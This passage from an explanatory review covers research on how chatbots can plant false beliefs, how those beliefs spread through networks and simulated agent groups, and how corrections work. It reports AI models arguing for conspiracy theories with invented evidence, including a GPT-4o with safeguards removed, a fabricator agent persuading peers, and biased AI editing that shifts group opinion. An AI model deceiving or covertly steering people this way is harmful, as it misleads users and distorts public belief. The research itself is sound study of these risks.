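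The same steepness makes early correction more effective than in the branching model. If the maker corrects half of the direct users before they tell anyone, leaving 5% instead of 10%, the 26% falls to under 9%. Correction becomes harder later, because people who took up the belief second-hand now count as sources for each other, and the belief may persist even after the users who started it give it up. The correction may also need two sources, in which case a phone call from her brother alone won't convince the sister that magnesium doesn't help.

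Knowing where each claim came from would help here in a way it doesn't in the other models, because she could then count her brother and her colleague as one source.

### When an AI edits what people write

In everything above, the AI talks to a person who then talks to others. AI can also rewrite the messages people send each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines this case with measurements, a model and an audit of a real product.

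The researchers first gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics and asked them to write or improve a social media post while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In a set of Twitter posts on six topics, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, shifted the opinion towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. It also turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers rated as favourable, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer proprietary model from OpenAI. The main analysis excludes such reversals because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view.

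The model is a variant of Friedkin–Johnsen. Person i no longer hears neighbour j's opinion x_j but an AI-edited version, f(x_j):

x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here x_i(0) is the anchor and W_ij is the weight that i gives to j. For the mathematical analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues let the AI pull every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν:

f(x) = c·x + (1 − c)·ν

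The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the AI sticks to the original (the paper calls it m, but m already has another meaning here). Putting this into the first equation amounts to giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always ν.

The main result compares two quantities. One is the one-off bias, the average change if the AI edited everybody's starting opinion once, which equals (1 − c) times the distance from the average opinion to ν. The other is the change in the population's average opinion in the long run. If everyone is equally stubborn and each person receives as much influence as they exert, then

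long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − c)) × one-off bias

With λ = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. If the average opinion starts at 0.4 and ν is 0.8, each edit moves opinion by 0.04 on average, but the population's average opinion ends up 0.11 higher. The bias grows because people's opinions shift slightly after they read edited posts, which affects what they write next, and the AI then edits those new posts as well. The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever c(1 − λ) is greater than λ.

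The multiplier is largest when the editing is lightest, so a large multiplier doesn't imply a large shift. It can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 4 in this example.

The researchers then simulated the process on real networks, using Gemma's measured edits instead of the straight line. They used a Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links, then repeated the simulation on a Facebook network of 4,039 users and a Google Plus network of 107,614. A fixed fraction of users, 60% in the main comparison, let the AI edit everything they wrote. On abortion, the long-run average moved in the direction of the AI's bias at every setting they tried, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The straight-line formula gives a multiplier that large only if people give their own starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less. The formula is only a rough guide to the simulations, but it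 suggests that the 8.9 figure applies to a very impressionable population.

The links in these networks are real, but the researchers drew each user's opinion and stubbornness at random. A follower link also shows only who could have read a post, not whether it changed their mind.

The paper doesn't discuss reversal, but its equations imply that the shift can be undone. Starting opinions never change in this model, so if the platform switches the editing off, the rule becomes ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen again and opinions return to where they would have settled without the AI. With λ = 0.3, at least 97% of the gap is gone after ten rounds. The model therefore supports the claim that AI can shift a whole population, but contradicts the claim that the shift would be irreversible. However, this reversibility follows from the model's assumption that people never adopt the shifted opinion as their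 own.

The audit examined X's "Explain this post" button, which prompts the Grok model to give background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and another language model classified the resulting 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. After statistical adjustment, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38).

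X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The one that made the difference was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap by 20 points. Without it, neither Grok's tendency to back pro-life posts more often nor its weaker tendency to contradict pro-choice posts more often was statistically significant. An operator could quickly delete that sentence. However, the posts date from 2016 and cover a single issue, and the researchers did not check whether readers of the explanations changed their minds.

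### A system that learns from the people it has influenced

Modeling re-entry requires another equation, because the AI's output now changes from round to round. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the DeGroot model. In each round, the AI's new output combines its previous output, with weight ρ, and a weighted average of people's current beliefs, with weight 1 − ρ. Each person gives the AI's output a weight β and divides the remaining weight among their usual contacts.

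In one model, an AI learns from a group's opinions and also influences them. The AI helps if it brings the group's final opinion closer to the average of everyone's independent first impressions, which is the best estimate the group could make. This improvement must hold across a range of social networks, because no developer knows the real one precisely. Some ways of weighting the training data achieve this if the AI updates slowly, but practically none do if it updates too fast, because it keeps counting opinions it has just shaped as new information. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do better than one global system.

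The same equations also apply to correction. Suppose a campaign has brought everyone's belief in the error back to 0, but the AI's output is still at 1. The group's belief then rises again and settles at β/(1 − ρ + β). With β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8 that is 0.5, so half of the error returns. If the AI updates faster, with ρ = 0.2, only a fifth returns. Slow updating helps Acemoglu and colleagues' AI to pool information, but it also makes the AI slow to drop a mistake. The developer can prevent the relapse at either speed by correcting the model at the same time as the people, and this takes a single correction even when millions of people need correcting.

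### What the models take for granted

None of these models specify how long a "round" lasts. When 40% of the shift survives a correction after one round, that round could be a couple of hours or half a year, and the chatbot maker's chances of acting in time depend on which it is. The models also assume that people listen to those who disagree with them as readily as to those who nearly agree. Bounded-confidence models drop this assumption, and in them a correction has no effect on people whose views are too far from it. The worked examples also assume that a correction succeeds completely with everyone who receives it, so they overstate how well individual reversal works.

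The weights are invented too. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes how to estimate them from data on people's opinions, but there are no such data for the man's talk with his sister. For AI-shaped beliefs, no published study appears to have measured how often a conversation moves an anchor, how long people who hear the belief second-hand keep it, or how many sources they need before they adopt it. Nor does anyone seem to have measured m for the beliefs or their corrections.

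A rough estimate of m would be of limited use, because small differences in m near 1 greatly change the total number of believers per user: five at 0.8, ten at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. If a survey could only place m between 0.5 and 0.95, correcting the user might reach anywhere from half of the believers to one in twenty.

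## Simulated groups and networks

Some researchers use language models to play the people in a simulation, instead of calculating each person's opinion as an average with weights the researchers choose. A program gives each model a role, shows it what the others have said, asks for its view and passes the answer on in the next round.

The role may be a short description of age, education and politics, or a "digital twin", for which the model receives a real person's earlier survey answers or interview. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of simulated participants. They are cheap and don't tire, and some researchers propose them for experiments that would be too risky with people.

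Simulation is very useful for research on false beliefs because researchers can plant hundreds of falsehoods without having to correct them afterward. In a real town, they would be obliged to correct everyone who picked one up, including people they could not trace. Researchers can also rerun the simulation without the chatbot, which gives them a comparison that no real population provides.

### A false claim after its source goes quiet

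In October 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a false belief outlasts its source (*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*). They wrote 540 false claims about invented things, for example that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022. In the main experiments, six copies of one model formed a group. One copy, the fabricator, was told to believe the claim and persuade the others. The other five, the "honest" agents, were not told to take either side.

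A simulated web started out with genuine background pages, none of which mentioned the invented thing. The fabricator then published an article and sent a message. In each of the ten rounds that followed, every agent

1. searched the web for the claim and saw the top three results,
2. read its neighbours' messages, answered "accept", "reject" or "uncertain", and wrote a short message of its own,
3. rewrote a private note of up to 300 words to carry into the next round, and
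4. published a supporting article if it had accepted the claim.

In one run with GPT-5.5, an honest agent first answered "uncertain", because the only page about the Rowan was the fabricator's and "independent evidence is insufficient". By the next round, two other honest agents had accepted the claim and written articles. The first agent's three search results were now those two articles and the fabricator's, and a neighbour also vouched for the wristband. The agent then accepted the claim and published its own article. The man's sister makes the same mistake when she counts her brother and her colleague as two sources.

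When asked directly, with no discussion or search, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The average was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

Plausibility made less difference than one might expect. Across four Qwen models, acceptance was 97.8% for ordinary claims, such as a band adding a member, and 82.4% for impossible ones, such as a claim about the largest prime number. By topic, it ranged from 98.1% in commerce to 72.4% in mathematics. Adding fabricators had little effect. With five honest agents, going from one fabricator to five raised acceptance from 84.4% to 88.5%. In groups of ten, the same change raised it from 83.4% to 89.4%, and a single fabricator convinced most of the nine honest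 agents.

To test whether the belief persisted, Yu and colleagues silenced the fabricator from round 5 and let the honest agents continue. The figures are the percentages of honest agents that accepted the claim.

| Model and type of claim | Round 5 | Round 10, fabricator silent | Round 10, fabricator active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, highly plausible | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, moderately plausible | 95.0 | 95.2 | 95.5 |
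| Qwen3-8B, implausible | 74.1 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, impossible | 71.4 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, highly plausible | 73.3 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderately plausible | 73.8 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, implausible | 50.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, impossible | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.9 |

Acceptance never changed by more than 0.8 points after the fabricator stopped. If people behaved like this, shutting down a misleading chatbot would do almost nothing to change the minds of those who already believed it.

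However, the fabricator's articles and those of the agents it had convinced stayed on the web. No page contradicted them and no news arrived, so an agent that found the same kind of page in every search had little reason to change its answer. The rounds also don't correspond to days or months, and a note that an agent rewrites each round doesn't necessarily fade as a memory does. In people, most of the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months.

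A further test shows that acceptance depended heavily on the articles. With web search as their only source, Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0% of the claims, slightly more than with search, conversation and notes together. With conversation alone, they accepted 27.5%. The search-only agents could not message each other, yet they were unanimous in accepting 84.8% of the claims. When honest agents never published anything, acceptance was still 83.1%. The agreement therefore arose mostly because five copies of one model read much the same pages and reached the same verdict, not because a belief spread through the group.

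The persistence result is strong evidence that false beliefs last while the web pages supporting them stay uncorrected. It is only weak evidence that they last through word of mouth, because Yu and colleagues did not delete the articles when the fabricator left. Agents with only their notes accepted 6.6% of claims, but they had never seen an argument for the claim, so the figure doesn't show what a convinced agent would do once the articles were gone. The withdrawal test also covered only two small models. In a separate test with 100 claims and a Qwen3-8B fabricator, Claude Opus 5 agents accepted 10% and GPT-5.5 agents 31%, so those models would have had far fewer false beliefs that could persist.

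The same experiment compared ways of fighting the claims, again with Qwen3-8B and a fabricator that fell silent at round 5.

| Measure | When it began | Agents accepting at the end | Claims accepted by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | from the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on the genuine pages | from the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
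| One article refuting the claim | after round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Platform notice to every honest agent | after round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

A single notice cut agents' acceptance of the claim by two thirds, even though every false article stayed online and the sender didn't need to know which agents believed it. This is evidence against the premise that broadcast corrections are too weak. But the notice also included an instruction not to treat the claim as established fact. Developers train models to follow instructions, so some of the drop may be due to obedience, which a health ministry can't count on from the public.

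The two preventive measures were at a disadvantage because the reminder was general and the labelled pages didn't mention the invented thing. An advance warning about the Rowan wristband might have worked much better. No measure brought acceptance back to its starting level. But among people, a debriefing lowered belief in a conspiracy that a chatbot had promoted to below its starting level, according to *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

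### An opponent, or an assistant that everyone consults

The fabricator had no opponent, but *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* also tested persuaders that had one. Its 4,400 runs used four OpenAI and Google models, 55 policy statements and five networks of 18 to 42 accounts, with links taken from Twitter. In each run, one agent argued for a statement over ten rounds, either alone or against a second agent arguing the opposite. After each round, the researchers calculated how much each of the remaining agents agreed with the statement, from 0 to 1, using the probabilities the model gave to seven possible answers.

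With a lone persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.1 towards its position, compared with only 22% to 52% in the densest network. When a second persuader argued the opposite side, average opinion ended much closer to what the model would have answered without any discussion. But the agents were split, and among GPT-4o agents the share who ended up against the statement rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two. Using an opposing persuader to offset the first could divide a human population in the same way.

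Second-hand influence was small. In the runs with two persuaders, reading a persuader's own posts was associated with a total belief shift of 0.16 to 0.32 over ten rounds. Reading the opposing persuader's position in another agent's words was associated with a further 0.015 to 0.053. With only one persuader, neither was consistently associated with belief change. Someone monitoring only the posts would have missed most of the shifts, because only 0.18% of the persuaded agents' messages announced a reversal.

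*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026), also released in October 2026, simulates something closer to ordinary chatbot use. Language models played people who discussed 50 controversial statements with acquaintances for seven rounds and, in most conditions, also consulted an AI assistant in every round. Across 50,000 group discussions, the researchers compared average ratings on a five-point scale between groups with and without an assistant.

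The assistant made the least difference, 0.069 points, when it was neutral, knew nothing about the user and served a mixed group. In groups of similar people, the same neutral assistant made a difference of 0.123, perhaps because it interrupted their agreement with each other. The largest effects came from an assistant that took a side and knew the user's profile. In mixed groups, an assistant that always disagreed made a difference of 0.123 without the profile and 0.211 with it. All of these differences are small on a scale of 1 to 5, and random variation between runs adds to them because the researchers ignored their direction.

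The effect of the profile doesn't match the results of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personal information barely made real people easier to persuade. This is probably because a simulated person consists of little more than a profile, so an assistant given that profile has nearly everything that will determine the reply. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people. They never removed the assistant, so their simulation doesn't show whether its effect would last once it was gone.

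### Do model agents behave like people?

The most direct comparison gave people and models the same choices. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, took data from 277 people who had chosen between energy policies and 284 who had chosen between messaging apps. Each option came with the share of peers who already supported or used it. The researchers then gave five models the participants' personal details and asked them to choose too. From the choices they estimated each person's or agent's adoption threshold, the share of contacts who must adopt something before that person does:

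threshold = (value of changing nothing − value of the option itself) / weight given to others' choices

If someone values changing nothing at 3 and the option at 2, and the weight is 4, the threshold is a quarter of their contacts. Doubling the weight halves the threshold.

All five models had lower thresholds than people. In the policy experiment, peer support made up 13% of what mattered to people, compared with 12% for GPT-5 mini and between 24% and 51% for the other four models. People's thresholds also tended to be very low or very high, so many would adopt almost at once and many almost never, while most agents' thresholds were low. A simulated population therefore has fewer of the stubborn members who stop a belief from spreading.

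Feng and colleagues used these thresholds in 155,520 simulations on 18 friendship networks from American schools. Adoption spread further in networks with more agents. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 20% of the people, support for a policy was 1.14 times as high as with people alone, and 2.22 times as many switched to a new app. The simulated agents and people could adopt something but not drop it, so the simulations can't test whether the spread can be reversed. Feng and colleagues warn that simulations with current models may overestimate how far something spreads among people.

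Simulated conversations show the same tendency. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial topics in groups of four, then built digital twins of them and had the twins hold the discussions. The twins' opinions converged much more than the people's did. Training models on the human discussions brought convergence closer to the human level, but the models' opinions still changed differently from people's.

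The anchor matters for persistence because it brings people back to their old opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen equations. The agents in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* gave the group's opinions more than 80% of the weight on average, leaving less than 20% for the anchor. DeepSeek V3 agents even fitted the DeGroot rule, which has no anchor. Simulated groups like these return to their old opinions slowly or not at all, even if people in the same position would return quickly.

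Simulation results depend on the model used. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Copies of one model also share training data and therefore blind spots, unlike members of a family or a cycling club.

Results vary more in groups that mix people with agents. The review *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes debates in which agents changed their views more often than people did and were less persuasive. But in a description game in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), once agents made up a third of the group, people adopted the agents' wording more than agents adopted theirs. That result may not extend to beliefs, since people can pick up a phrase without believing anything new.

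Simulations do better at predicting how individuals answer surveys. Hullman and colleagues report one project in which digital twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In another, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects from 156 experiments. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human studies had found none. A simulation that shows a belief spreading is therefore weak evidence that it would spread among people. Hullman and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose what to test, or combining their results with human data that can correct their bias. Nobody has yet repeated the withdrawal test with human groups.

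People can also check many beliefs against the world. Someone who tried to buy a Rowan wristband would find that no shop sells one, and the man with the cramps may notice that the tablets don't help. The simulated agents couldn't make such checks, so their false beliefs probably last longer than people's, at least on subjects where people can test their beliefs in daily life.

Real chatbots search the web too, though, so agents used to study re-entry through web search are not standing in for people. After the discussions, Yu and colleagues asked the agents for recommendations, such as which members of a band to follow. Even when the agents could search again, the invented name appeared in 13% to 73% of answers, depending on the model. A person who asked a chatbot such a question could pick up a false belief from a discussion among agents alone.

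## Experiments on correcting beliefs that a chatbot induced

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people will give up a belief that a chatbot has talked them into, which simulated agents can't show. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports their four experiments with 3,996 American adults. The paper expands on an earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. On average, a second conversation with an AI lowered belief by more than the first had raised it.

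### Persuasion and correction in one sitting

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they half believed it. They rated their confidence in a one-sentence version of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages and typically sent four or five. Afterwards they rated their confidence in the theory again. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

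| Experiment | Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it. Belief fell by 14.0 points in those conversations.

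Everyone whom a model had tried to convince then went through a debriefing meant to correct what the model had told them. They first read that the AI may have used false information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's instructions, and was tasked with rebutting each false claim. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

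In the first experiment, belief dropped 19.2 points after the correction from its level after the persuasion, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it dropped 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below the start. The correction also worked in the fourth experiment, after persuasion by newer models. One participant's belief in the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation with the persuader, then fell to 10 after the correction.

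Correction can therefore reverse a belief that a chatbot induced in an individual, at least on average and immediately afterwards. Belief ended below its starting level, which is overcorrection if the aim is to restore the earlier belief. The result looks better if the aim is accuracy, because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

The conditions were close to ideal, though. The participants were still at their computers, the correcting model had access to every claim they had heard, and they had had no chance to tell anyone. The man with the leg cramps would be harder to correct a month later, after buying the tablets and recommending them to his family. The researchers debriefed everyone in the persuasion group for ethical reasons, so no comparison group gave a third rating without a correction. Some participants may have lowered their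 rating because they had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims, although Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people in online experiments rarely answer to please the researcher.

The third rating covered only the theory the participant had discussed. In exploratory analyses, the persuasion had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that never came up, which is close to what Guingrich and colleagues call a cascade. The researchers measured belief in those other theories only before the debriefing, so they could not tell whether rebutting one theory also lowered belief in the others.

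The third experiment shows a case in which a correction of this kind, which rebuts false claims one by one, may have few to rebut. When the model had to use accurate claims, the share of false ones in its case for the theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its persuasive effect fell by about 60%. Part of the drop in persuasion came from the roughly one in seven conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

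### Why some corrections leave a residue

The detail in the debriefing probably mattered a lot. Many studies end with a short, general statement that some of the content was false. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested such statements in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. People who had seen misinformation about COVID-19 were 14.3 percentage points more hesitant about vaccines than people who had seen unrelated content. Among those who read a standard debriefing before answering, the gap was still 8.4 points, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

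Standard debriefings worked better against harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, than against political claims, which needed a stronger correction. When participants read a full fact-check right after answering and ticked a box affirming that the content was false, their accuracy on these claims improved by more than two points on a seven-point scale. The debriefing in the conspiracy experiments included both steps. But people who have just affirmed that there is no evidence for a claim may answer the next question the same way only to be consistent, and Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change is sincere or lasts.

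A banner telling chatbot users that "some earlier answers may have contained errors" is similar to the standard debriefing. It could be enough to correct beliefs about magnesium, which few people feel strongly about, but probably not beliefs about vaccines.

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how information keeps influencing people after it is corrected, most famously with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read 10 to 15 statements. An early one suggests that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire, and a later one withdraws this. When researchers then ask what could have caused the explosions, people still tend to mention the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that this "continued influence effect" appears even in people who demonstrably remember the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation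 improve the effectiveness* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that a correction usually helps, but people who read one often still rely on the false cause more than people who were never told it.

Misinformation still affects people after it is corrected, but the average effect is small. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = −.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. An effect of that size accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers.

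Averages like this include both large and small effects, depending on the kind of claim. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 results on how far corrections reduce belief. The effect was r = .48 for misinformation that researchers made up for an experiment and only .14 for real-world misinformation. It was .27 for health and .15 for politics. The conspiracy theories in the chatbot experiments came from the real world, but much of the evidence the models offered was invented and new to the participants. The correction may have worked so well because it mostly targeted claims that participants had only just encountered.

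Researchers still dispute whether corrections work for science misinformation in general. Butler and colleagues responded to a meta-analysis on the subject by Chan and Albarracin with *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

Whether a claim is negative or positive can also matter. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of negative and positive claims by about the same amount. The negative claims had influenced people more to begin with, so part of their effect remained. If the same is true of chatbots, an answer that frightens someone off a medicine would still influence them more after a correction than an answer that recommends one.

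### How long a correction holds

A correction may also wear off. In the sleeper effect, people remember a claim but forget the warning that came with it, and the claim becomes more believable with time. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, tested for this effect among readers of an Irish news site. In May 2020, each participant saw four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones, such as one claiming that people who drink more than three cups of coffee a day get milder symptoms. The debriefing showed participants the invented stories again and explained why each was false.

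A week later, 1,547 of the participants answered a second survey. They rated the invented stories at 20.6 out of 100 for truthfulness, down from 28.9. They also trusted the invented stories that the researchers had corrected (18.9) slightly less than those they were seeing for the first time (22.1). The invented stories had no delayed effect on what people planned to do.

Their memory of where the stories came from was worse. Of those who had seen the coffee story in the first survey, 9.8% said they remembered it but named a source outside the study or couldn't name one, compared with 4.5% of people who had never seen it. For a story about a dangerous vaccine, the figures were 7.1% and 2.1%. Some people mentioned social media or a friend. People can thus accept that a claim is false and still attribute it to the wrong source, which would make it harder to trace an AI-shaped belief to its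 origin by asking those who hold it.

Even after a second debriefing, 22% of participants said they believed one of the invented stories, which claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy. Greene and Murphy also had no group without a debriefing, because they did not want to send people away misinformed during a pandemic, so some of the decline in belief might have happened anyway.

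Corrections can hold for a few days even when the false belief is about a person's own past. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers tried to give people false memories of an event, and 52% came to believe it had happened. Right after a debriefing, 6.8% still believed it, and 8% did three days later.

No one appears to have tested whether correcting a belief that a chatbot induced still has an effect weeks later. The closest evidence concerns conspiracy beliefs that people already held before talking to an AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI talked people out of such beliefs and the effect lasted at least two months.

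The fading of a correction should also matter less when the belief is recent. If someone has held a belief for ten years and the correction wears off, they can return to the old belief. But a belief that a chatbot produced last week also fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, so if both wear off, the person ends up roughly where they started. The correction fails only if it fades faster than the belief does, or if the person hears the claim again.

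### Beliefs that other people share

The man's sister got her belief from someone she trusts, and half the family may now share it. *Just the Facts* comes closest to testing whether that makes a belief harder to correct. Its two experiments involved 2,193 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100.

The first experiment varied how the AI argued against the theory. An ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. It made no detectable difference if the AI was much briefer, if participants knew that it wanted to change their minds, or if the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points. When the AI could not use evidence and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Most of the effect seems to come from the facts, and the researchers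 suggest that a person with the same facts might be about as effective.

In the second experiment, a conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in a control group that talked about something else, such as cats and dogs. A single written message lowered it by 11.8 points and had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%). Unlike a conversation, a message can be forwarded to people who picked up the belief second-hand. The man could send his sister the text that changed his mind, though it might work less well on her because the AI in the experiment wrote each message to answer the reader's own reasons for believing.

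Before the conversation, participants also rated how many of their friends and relatives had said they shared the belief, from 0 (none) to 100 (all). These ratings did not significantly predict how well the correction worked (p = .24). Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the corrective conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did.

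Costello, Pennycook and Rand count this as evidence that social support doesn't block correction. It does rule out the strongest version of that worry, but the 7.3-point effect is only a little more than half the average effect of about 13 points. The estimated slope was −0.065 points of effect for each point on the scale, so someone whose friends all agree would be about 6.5 points harder to move than someone whose friends don't. The credible interval runs from 19 points harder to 6 points easier, which is compatible with no difference and also with a correction that does nothing for people at the top of the scale. The analysis was post hoc, and participants were asked only whether their friends agreed, so we don't know whether the belief had come from those friends.

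In older research, Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times before the correction, and when the correction came after a delay. All three conditions may apply to the sister, who heard about magnesium from her brother and again from a colleague, weeks before any correction appeared. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation. For her that source is her brother, so a phone call from him may work better than a notice from a company whose product she has never used.

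### A chatbot that corrects itself

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) tested corrections on people who had heard a false claim directly from a chatbot. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk about hobbies and food, Drew made a false statement about health, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the same session, one group read a correction on a webpage, another got it from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third got it from Drew itself.

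Belief in the false statement fell by similar amounts, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. With about 40 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, so it doesn't contradict the finding that corrections from the original source work better. People did rate Drew as more trustworthy when it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than when the correction came from elsewhere (4.8).

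In data that *Just the Facts* pools from three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about two extra points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. A user who stops trusting chatbots after a bad answer could therefore be somewhat harder for a chatbot to correct later, although the chatbot's effect was still large among people with little trust. Trust also makes people easier to mislead. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and trust in AI rose during conversations in which GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory.

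### Who receives the correction

The researchers in these experiments showed the correction to every participant. Outside an experiment, the share of false belief a correction removes overall is roughly the share of believers it reaches times the share of the belief it removes in each of them. If we take the estimates at face value, the standard debriefing in the vaccine study removed about 41% of the misinformation's effect. A vague notice that was equally effective and reached everyone would remove as much false belief as a perfect correction that reached 41% of believers.

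Of the 4,228 people in Greene and Murphy's first survey, just over half gave a valid email address, and 1,738 (41%) completed a five-minute follow-up a week later. Reaching even that share of a chatbot's users with a correction may be difficult, because the survey participants had volunteered for research and knew who was writing to them. A chatbot maker can show a correction inside the product the next time the user opens it, but the user's family won't see it.

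Strong corrections can also make the average belief misleading. In the first conspiracy experiment, the correction removed 1.4 times as much belief as the persuasion had added. If a chatbot's maker achieved the same correction in 71% of its users and never reached the rest, average belief would return to its starting level while 29% of users still held the belief.

Very little evidence compares how many people a correction reaches with how many the original claim reached. Sen and Lee, citing earlier work, write that retractions on webpages "often fail to reach those exposed to the original error", but they give no figure. No one seems to have counted how many of the people who heard a claim that began with a chatbot later heard the correction.

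People who got a belief second-hand might also correct it by asking a chatbot, which would avoid the problem that nobody knows who they are. In *Just the Facts*, the AI used only what the believer told it and needed no record of where the belief came from. If the man's sister asks whether magnesium helps with cramps, a model with the right answer can give her the evidence even if it has no record that her brother used a chatbot.

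How much this would help depends on how many people check what a relative tells them, which nobody has measured for these beliefs either. People who are already convinced have little reason to ask. The sister would also need to ask a model that no longer makes the mistake. If she asks the one that advised her brother and its maker hasn't fixed it yet, it will probably recommend magnesium again, and she may count that as a third independent opinion.

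## Experiments on whether people pass on what a machine taught them

To find out whether people would spread what an AI had told them, Costello and colleagues added a writing task to the last of their four experiments on conspiracy theories, which had 1,272 participants. Before talking with the AI, each participant wrote a hypothetical public post about the conspiracy theory they had chosen and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. After the conversation, they wrote and rated another post.

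Five language models scored every post from 0 (argues against the theory) to 100 (argues for it), and the researchers took the median. A participant counted as willing to spread the theory if both the post's score and the likelihood of sharing it were above 50. The table shows how the share of such participants changed, in percentage points.

| Conversation | Would share a post for the theory | Would share a post against it |
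|---|---|---|
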